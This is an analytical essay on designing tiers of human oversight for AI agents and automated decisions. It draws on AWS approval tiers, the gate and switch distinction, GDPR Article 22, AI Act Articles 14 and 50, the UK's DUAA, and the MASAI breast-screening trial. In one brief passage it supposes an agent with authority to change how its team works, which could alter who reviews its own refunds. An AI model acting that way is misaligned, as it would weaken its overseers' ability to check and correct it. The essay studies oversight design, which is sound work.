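- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
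- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

The refund might be H1 if the courier has already recorded the grinder as damaged. It might be H4 if the customer is furious and says the grinder also ruined a worktop, because somebody has to judge the claim and calm the customer down. The shop can compare this grade with the agent's level of autonomy. It needs both scales to see that running an agent at level 5 on H4 work would be a mistake.

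Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. They also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate the same tasks. H3 was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog post on the study, H2 was the most common choice in 35.6% of occupations and H4 in 16.3%. Only editors mostly chose H5.

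Workers and experts gave the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement on 47.5%, and on 16.4% they were two levels higher, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. On the remaining tasks, about a quarter, workers chose less human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of collaboration they desired, but the survey asked how much would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered H4 may have wanted to stay in charge, or may have expected AI to do the job badly. So the gap may partly be a disagreement about what AI can do. The experts' ratings are also rough, as their agreement was 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

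In a separate question, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task entirely, and people who rated the same task often disagreed. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, income and attitudes to AI, the task itself explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. The figure rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. A company that based its tiers on occupational averages would therefore disappoint many of its workers.

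Two of the tasks resemble parts of the refund job. Payroll clerks rated handing over corrections to people's pay at 4.60 out of 5 on average. Ticket agents rated handing over the tracing of customers' lost baggage at 1.50, the joint lowest score in the study. Each average comes from at most ten people, but the contrast is plausible, because employees may be happy to let software correct an amount of money while wanting to deal with an upset customer themselves. The survey did not include customers, who may also care whether a person reads their complaint.

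The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents, and only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mostly at H5. These ratings reflect the AI of early 2025, and the one for mathematicians is already badly out of date. Tiers based on how serious an error would be should last longer than tiers based on what AI can't yet do, which need frequent revision.

### Three tiers for an agent's actions

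AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, engineering guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts individual actions by their impact and reversibility. In the *autonomous* tier, for low-risk and reversible actions, the agent goes ahead. In the *notify* tier, for medium-risk actions, it goes ahead but notifies an operator. In the *approve* tier, for high-risk or irreversible actions, it waits for a person's explicit consent. The shop's agent might look up an order autonomously, notify an operator when it issues store credit that the shop can cancel, and ask for approval before it sends money to a card.

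AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't ignore them. An automated filter first removes anything that breaks a fixed policy, which leaves the ambiguous cases for people. Each request to a reviewer includes the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the action's impact and a list of the agent's actions so far. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The company running the agent logs who decided, when and why, and monitors the length of the review queue.

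The guidance gives no figures for low, medium and high risk, and its rule for irreversible actions is too broad. If a shop can't recover refunds after paying them, the rule means a person must review even a $3 refund for late delivery. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, an account of a conference talk, justifies these checks by arguing that a human checkpoint costs a trivial amount compared with a wrong action. But suppose a review costs $2 of an employee's time and catches 80% of errors. By the threshold formula, *c* / (*h* × *L*), reviewing a $3 refund is worth the cost only if the chance of error is above 83%. For the $90 grinder, the threshold is just under 3%.

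Sending every small refund to a person would also wear out the reviewers. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamp approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on automation in software security, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". That is a good argument for caution when an error could be ruinous. But a wrong $3 refund is only a cost even if it can't be reversed, so irreversibility should count towards the size of the loss without deciding the tier by itself.

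Researchers also disagree about what determines reversibility. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much autonomy a company allows its agents, treats actions as less reversible when agents have more autonomy. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the tool and how hard its effects are to undo in practice, whoever authorises the action. The second view is right about the payment itself, since money is as hard to recover from a customer's card when an employee sent it as when an agent did. But closer supervision can help somebody notice an error while it is still easy to fix. If the shop holds every refund for a day, an employee can spot a mistake and cancel the payment in that time. That delay might justify moving the refund from approve to notify.

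Tiers can also depend on an agent's track record. AWS describes a system that combines five measures into a trust score and moves agents between four tiers as the score changes. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that repeated approvals of similar actions may show that the actions are safe to automate, while frequent overrides may mean the agent needs tighter limits.

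Reviewers who approve work out of habit produce many approvals, so an agent judged by its approvals could earn more freedom because nobody was checking it. The shop should count approvals towards the agent's record only if the reviewers also catch deliberately planted errors. The AWS score includes the results of "honeypots", or planted traps.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux object that a scale with a little more human input at each step hides a difference in what the person causes. They made the point about levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, but it applies equally to approve and notify, two of the three AWS tiers. An action that needs approval doesn't happen until a person approves it, while one subject to a veto goes ahead unless a person stops it.

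Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in a decision. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without them, and on the loop if it produces one by default but they can prevent or change it. A compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if they give it without thinking, because the decision has no effect until they sign.

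Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop. In *synchronous* oversight, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. In *asynchronous* oversight, a person reviews decisions afterwards, for example in weekly audits, and can change only later ones. In *anticipatory* oversight, a person sets limits in advance and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. A limit that nobody can revisit counts as part of the design. The shop could use any of the three for refunds.

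| Rule for refunds | What happens if the supervisor is away | Supervisor's position |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays once the supervisor approves | The customer waits | Gate |
| The agent pays after 24 hours unless the supervisor cancels | The customer gets the money | Switch, synchronous |
| The agent pays at once, and the supervisor audits a weekly sample | The customer gets the money | Switch, asynchronous |
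| The agent pays at once, up to a limit that the supervisor sets and revises | The customer gets the money, up to the limit | Switch, anticipatory |

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate. The car also picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, which makes the driver a switch. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the driver has no real-time oversight of the braking. But if the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, that is anticipatory oversight.

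*Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses the same constraint as the ratio of the time available for a decision to the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, nobody can approve each action. For emergency braking, the ratio is far below one. For a refund, it is usually well above one because the customer can wait a few hours, so a shop can't cite lack of time as a reason to remove human approval. Live chat replies are closer to emergency braking, so the shop may have to control them mainly through rules set beforehand.

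Whether a reviewer is a gate or a switch can depend on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux class decisions "released only after batch review" as synchronous oversight with a delay, and therefore as a switch. By their own definition, this is correct only if the batch goes out when nobody objects. If somebody has to release it, that person is a gate. The same applies when an AWS approval request times out. The reviewer remains a gate if the safe default is to withhold the refund, but becomes a switch if the system pays after an hour without a response, even if the screen still shows an "approve" button.

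### Does a break in kind defeat graded scales?

Recent scales sometimes conceal the break. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) builds five levels from four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works. These distinctions are useful. A refund agent that can start tasks might notice a faulty batch of grinders and pay customers who hadn't complained, while one that can change how the team works might alter who reviews its refunds.

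Hasan and colleagues match their "delegated executor" level to both level 5 and level 6 of the ten-level scale. An agent that pays only with approval can therefore receive the same grade as one that pays unless somebody objects. Their next level up requires human approval for critical decisions, but they match it to levels 6 and 7, where the computer acts without approval.

The roles proposed by Feng and colleagues also mix gates and switches. An approver is a gate only for the actions on the approval list. The description of the consultant doesn't specify what the agent does if nobody answers its question. This is a good reason to apply Baum and Laux's distinction to each kind of action instead of the whole agent. For example, the shop's supervisor could be a gate for refunds over $50 and a switch for smaller ones.

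A switch can be safer than a gate. Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a day for $90 each, and 10 of them are wrong. With a gate, a supervisor who has to approve all 200 and catches 10% of the errors stops one wrong refund. With a switch, refunds go out the next day unless the supervisor cancels them, and the supervisor studies only the 40 riskiest. If those include eight of the wrong ones and the supervisor catches 80% of them, the supervisor stops about six. The switch then prevents about six times as much loss, and the supervisor reviews a fifth as many requests.

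If the supervisor is ill for a day and nobody takes over, the gate delays 190 legitimate refunds, while the switch lets all 10 wrong ones through. A shop might reasonably prefer the wrong refunds to the delay, but a hospital whose agent can order drugs might prefer the delay.

Baum and Laux accept that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement provides no real oversight, and present their categories as a complement to levels of automation. Their objection shows that one number can't describe human control, but grading is still possible. A grade for the amount or quality of human input needs a second entry recording what happens if the person does nothing.

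Baum and Laux use a different second dimension, which is whether people form their judgements independently of the system. In *complementary* arrangements, people could in principle reach the same judgement by other means. In *hybrid* ones, their judgement depends on the system, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only in an AI-generated overlay. Hybrid judgement can develop slowly. After a year of reading the agent's fraud scores, the shop's supervisor may have learned to suspect the same kinds of customers as the agent does, and may then miss the errors it tends to make. Including the agent's reasoning in approval requests, as AWS recommends, saves time but could encourage this dependence. The shop could have reviewers record their own view of some claims before they see the agent's.

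### Shared variables and missing ones

Stakes come into all three graded proposals. Feng and colleagues use them to choose between an operator and an approver, AWS uses them to set tiers, and Shao and colleagues asked workers about uncertainty and high-stakes decisions before asking how much collaboration a task needed. Baum and Laux leave stakes out because their categories describe a person's causal position, not how much oversight a decision deserves.

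The scales treat reversibility less consistently. AWS uses it as a criterion for its tiers. Feng and colleagues consider the related idea of containment when they allow a human to be only an observer in a closed environment, but a contained mistake may still be irreversible. The survey behind the Human Agency Scale includes no question about reversibility.

Ease of checking may matter most for deciding where people should spend their time, but the AWS tiers omit it. Shao and colleagues found that routine tasks with easily verified results tended to need less human involvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* asks whether a check exists that is independent of the AI system that took the action. Suppose one customer reports a duplicate $90 charge and another reports a broken $90 grinder. The two refunds have the same impact and are equally hard to reverse, so AWS would put them in the same tier.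 But ordinary software can confirm the duplicate charge from the payment records, while the grinder may require a person to look at a photograph.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also asks whether an adversary can influence what the system sees. With a refund agent, an adversary plainly can, since the people who write its input are asking it for money. If customers learn that claims under $50 go through without review, some will claim $49, so a low-stakes tier can attract the errors it was supposed to limit.

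The proposals provide little help with measuring how well human reviewers catch errors. Feng and colleagues would have testers log how users get involved, and AWS has companies log approvals and watch the queue, but none of the four proposals requires measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. A shop could follow any of them and still not know whether its supervisor stops one in ten wrong refunds or eight in ten. The proposals also don't set a limit on how many cases one person can review properly. Cheng and Cheng also consider who should decide, such as a manager for large payments or a specialist for a legal complaint, but choosing someone with the right job title doesn't guarantee that they will have enough time to read the case.

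The action-by-action tiers also miss losses that accumulate. If the shop requires approval only above $50, an agent that wrongly accepts 200 claims of $45 in a day gives away $9,000 without requesting approval. A daily cap on total refunds, a form of anticipatory oversight, could stop the payments long before they reached that amount.

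## Law: from the "solely automated" test to proportionate oversight

An online shop can choose its own tiers of oversight for refunds, but companies have less freedom when software decides who gets a loan or a job. European data protection law applies a yes-or-no test, restricting such decisions if they are "solely" automated. More recent rules in the EU, and guidance in Singapore, match the amount of human oversight to the risk.

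### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

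Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. If nobody does and one of the exceptions covers the decision, the applicant can ask for human intervention afterwards. This gives a bank a reason to employ someone to confirm every refusal, because it would then owe applicants none of the Article 22 safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which rule out token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

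The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

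The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22, even though the bank decides whether to lend. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

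Having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. But the judgment doesn't settle how much influence a score needs to fall under the article. A lender that follows low scores in "almost all cases" is an easy example, and one that follows 70% of them would be harder. The rate of agreement is also a poor guide to whether the employee actually reviews the refusals. An employee who confirms 98 of every 100 recommended refusals may be approving them out of habit, or may have read every file and corrected the only two mistakes. Telling these apart requires the catch rate, the share of mistakes the employee corrects, and the court had no evidence about it.

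Once a decision counts as significant, the test also applies in much the same way whatever is at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data. A mortgage applicant would have the same right. Breaking the rule can also be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

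### Article 14 and oversight in proportion to risk

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company that develops the system must build these measures in, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. Article 14 can be satisfied by giving a person the means to stop the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person must approve a decision before it takes effect.

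The developer must also enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things shown in the table, which uses the example of a loan officer who works with a credit-scoring system.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
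| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score makes an ordinary file look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Lend to somebody with a low score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Suspend scoring and go back to manual assessment |

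All of these describe what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, review coverage or time per case, so a bank that reviews every refusal and a bank that reviews one in fifty could both call their oversight commensurate.

The duty on automation bias is especially modest because it concerns only awareness of the bias, not its effects. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about the errors made them follow fewer false instructions but didn't help them notice events the aid had missed. A loan officer with similar training might question more of the system's refusals and still overlook the bad loans it approves.

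Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer rejects 80% of them, one reviewer would let 20 through. Two would let through only four if their mistakes were unrelated, but closer to 20 if the same lookalikes fooled both. The word "separately" is therefore important, given that Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, missed as much as people working alone. Requiring both reviewers to agree also means losing more genuine matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the loss can rise from 5% to almost 10%.

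A large exception to the two-person rule covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum whenever EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so if oversight were tiered by severity alone, they would be among the last to be exempt. The best argument for the exception is that a second check could cause delay, for example when police are looking for an armed suspect, but that would justify only a narrower exception for emergencies.

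### When the rules apply

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce it.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Labelling of AI text on matters of public interest (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14 for listed uses such as credit, recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
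| Article 14 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, if already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems in private hands may stay exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully puts a credit-scoring system on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design, even if the developer keeps selling new copies of the same model. This exemption matters more for a scoring formula that a bank leaves unchanged for ten years than for software that changes every few months. In the meantime, Article 22, with its two outcomes, remains the main EU rule on human involvement in these decisions.

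### Labels for AI text that nobody has checked

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which already applies, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest has to label it. The label is unnecessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or most advertisements.

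According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a review is sufficient only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. It isn't enough to run a spell-check, have a written editorial policy, use another AI system as the reviewer or approve the text quickly without real engagement. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption lapses. Publishers who break the labelling rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

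The exemption depends on what kind of checking people do, regardless of how much of the text they wrote. If an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article and changes nothing, the newspaper can publish it without a label. (Copyright law has a separate test for human authorship.) But the standard is demanding if publishers take it seriously. An editor who handles 200 AI summaries in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, which is rarely enough to verify a council's budget figures.

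A publisher can also skip the review and label the text as AI-generated. A weather service might do this with an AI-written storm warning, because waiting for an official's approval could do more harm than an occasional mistake. The same warning needs no label if an official approves it first. Labelling is a lighter tier of oversight for cases where speed matters, but it leaves readers to spot errors, and they are usually less able to do so than a reviewer. A bank can't rely on a label in this way, because telling applicants that nobody checked the decision to refuse them doesn't make that decision lawful under Article 22.

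### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act requires anyone applying that test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

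The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can generally let software refuse loans if it tells applicants about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to a human. The law firm Wiggin points out that strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

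The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so the details depend largely on the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to the legal publisher Chambers, human involvement has to be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An appeal to a manager a week later is a safeguard, but the original decision is still automated.

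Suppose an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applications, and a manager reads the other 100 carefully and picks five people to interview. Nobody influenced the 900 rejections, so under the ICO's approach those decisions are solely automated, even though the employer can truthfully describe the hiring as human-led. The test works only if the employer applies it to each decision rather than to the hiring process as a whole.

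The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Final guidance might help, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

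UK organisations now have less reason to fake human involvement than EU ones. An EU lender whose human review turns out to be nominal may have made thousands of unlawful decisions, while a UK lender mostly owes its applicants information and a way to challenge the result. But the UK approach relies on applicants to complain, and someone who never learns why they were rejected may not realise they have grounds to do so.

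### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) comes closer to a true system of tiers. An organisation rates both the probability and the severity of harm to someone from an AI decision as high or low. It uses the resulting two-by-two matrix to choose between a human in the loop, a human "over the loop", who supervises and can take control, and a human out of the loop. An online shop's product recommendations could run with nobody in the loop, because a bad suggestion does little damage. The framework also tells organisations to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it isn't in high-speed trading.

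Probability and severity are *p* and *L* in the formula for when review is worthwhile. Feasibility is a rough substitute for *c*, the cost of a review, but the matrix omits *h*, the catch rate. This omission matters most for harms that are severe but improbable. A system that makes a 1,000,000-dollar mistake once in 1,000 cases loses an average of 1,000 dollars per case, as does one that makes a 2,000-dollar mistake in every second case. The second system's reviewer finds errors often and so has good reason to keep looking. The first system's reviewer may go for weeks without finding one, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions. An organisation that adds a human reviewer because the potential harm is severe may therefore be relying on human attention where it is weakest.

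In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a version for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It keeps the idea of weighing likelihood against impact and adds limits on what an agent can access, such as tools and data. Organisations are to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends auditing whether human oversight remains effective. This partly fills the gap in the earlier matrix, although the framework doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

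### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that most such rules rest on an untested assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Chiodo and colleagues summarise the policies as taking three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising human discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Article 22 is an example of the first, and the UK's new test includes elements of the third.

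Green first argues that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they overrule one, they often make the decision worse. He then argues that the policies do harm because this oversight fails. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official instead of the agency or the vendor. Chiodo and colleagues connect this to what Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone", in which the human protects the system by absorbing the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. They want the law to distinguish between kinds of human involvement, so that a person who could only accept or reject a result doesn't become the scapegoat for it.

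Experiments on unfair recommendations mostly support the first step. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a large one. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the discriminatory system. Those using the fair system showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

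An earlier American experiment found that human oversight can add unfairness. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen had members of the public estimate the risk that criminal defendants posed before trial, with help from a risk score. The participants predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also responded to the score unevenly, which raised risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

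Discrimination often can't be seen in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 qualified men for interview and 45 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each rejected woman's file contains some plausible reason to prefer another candidate, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time may find nothing to correct. The pattern appears only when someone compares the totals. An audit of a month's decisions may therefore be more effective against this kind of error than having a human in the loop for each decision.

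But Green's first step is too strong as a general claim about people. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the people in Green and Chen's experiment, they were experienced and could consult information beyond the score. Whether people can oversee an algorithm seems to depend on the task, what they know about the case and how the error appears.

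That variation is a good reason for lawmakers to demand evidence that each arrangement works. Green similarly proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight is effective, and that the public should then have a say. Article 14 of the AI Act could provide a basis for this, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A regulator could reasonably interpret that as a duty to test the overseers as well as the software.

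Such a test wouldn't be very expensive for errors that are visible in a single case. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a team catches more than 80% of a system's errors. The organisation plants 100 known errors in the team's ordinary work, and the team passes if it catches at least 87. A team with a true catch rate of 90% would pass about seven times out of eight. Skitka's students, who resisted about 35% of their aid's false instructions, would have almost no chance of passing. Discrimination needs a different test, in which the organisation submits equally qualified applications from men and women and compares the final decisions after human review. If 60% of applications from one group succeeded and 45% from the other, a test with about 170 applications from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

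Testing reviewers with planted errors has weaknesses. The errors may be easier to spot than real ones, reviewers may try harder if they suspect a test, and a company that designs its own test has an interest in passing. A result from last year may also be of little use to a regulator if the team's workload has since tripled. An outside body could deal with most of these problems, at some extra cost, by writing the errors and repeating the test without notice.

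Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a team fails. The obvious first step is more training. If that doesn't help, the organisation shouldn't be able to count its reviewers as a safeguard, and it would have to stop using the system for those decisions unless the system is accurate and fair enough to run without them.

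## Breast screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists read an image

An organisation usually has to plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss. Breast screening has a partial substitute, because many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms before the woman's next appointment. Doctors call a cancer found between two screening rounds an interval cancer. Researchers can count these to check what happens when a programme gives some images less human attention. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this with more than 100,000 women.

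European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader detected an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. In Sweden, where two readers find about five per 1,000, a gain of that size means that doubling the reading increases detection by nearly 10%. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and demand is growing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, predicts that the workload will rise as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

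### How the score sets the tier

In MASAI, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker had set the scale so that about a tenth of images would fall on each whole number. Two radiologists read each image that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

| Score | Readers | What the readers see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | One | The score |
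| 8–9 (intermediate risk) | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% (extra high risk) | Two | The same, plus a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists first read each image without the marks, then switched them on, but they could see the score from the start. As was already normal in the region, the second reader could also see the first reader's assessment, so the two readings weren't independent. Readers could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

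A person read every image, so every tier was human-in-the-loop with 100% review coverage. Only the number of readers changed. Designers of oversight usually try to keep the machine's opinion from swaying the reviewer, but in MASAI, Lång and colleagues showed readers the score to influence them. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was rare among the images in front of them, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common.

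### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. Sixteen radiologists read the images for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The results came out in three stages. The first analysis, of about 80,000 women, was a safety check. The researchers could have halted the trial if detection had fallen to three cancers per 1,000, but it hadn't. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

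| Outcome | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, so the time saved is an estimate. If a radiologist reads 50 images an hour, as Lång and colleagues assumed, the saving among the first 80,000 women was 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

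The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly ruled out a 20% increase but did not establish that interval cancers fell.

The gain in sensitivity, the closest measure here to a catch rate, probably overstates the benefit too. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Chance may explain part of the difference, but many of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have surfaced at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save lives, but a woman whose cancer would never have surfaced is treated for something that would not have harmed her.

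Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group did not have more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with unnecessary treatment, than the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should help to show whether AI mainly brought diagnoses forward. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round.

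### Moving the cut-off

Lång and colleagues published the number of women and cancers at each score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Radiologists found 244 cancers among these women, 208 of them in the 2,875 images that scored 10. Another 23 were in the 3,212 images that scored 9, and seven were in the 3,139 that scored 8. The 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7 contained six.

The table below gives a rough projection, based on these figures, of the effect of other cut-offs. The projection assumes that a second reader adds one cancer for every ten that the first finds, in line with the meta-analysis, and that this ratio holds at every score. The saving is relative to the control group's 83,231 readings.

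| Rule | Readings | Saving | Cancers found, compared with the trial's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every image | 83,160 | 0% | About 4 more |
| Two readers for scores 8–10 | 52,696 | 37% | About 3 more |
| Two readers for scores 9–10 | 49,557 | 40% | About 2 more |
| Two readers for score 10 (the trial's rule) | 46,345 | 44% | – |
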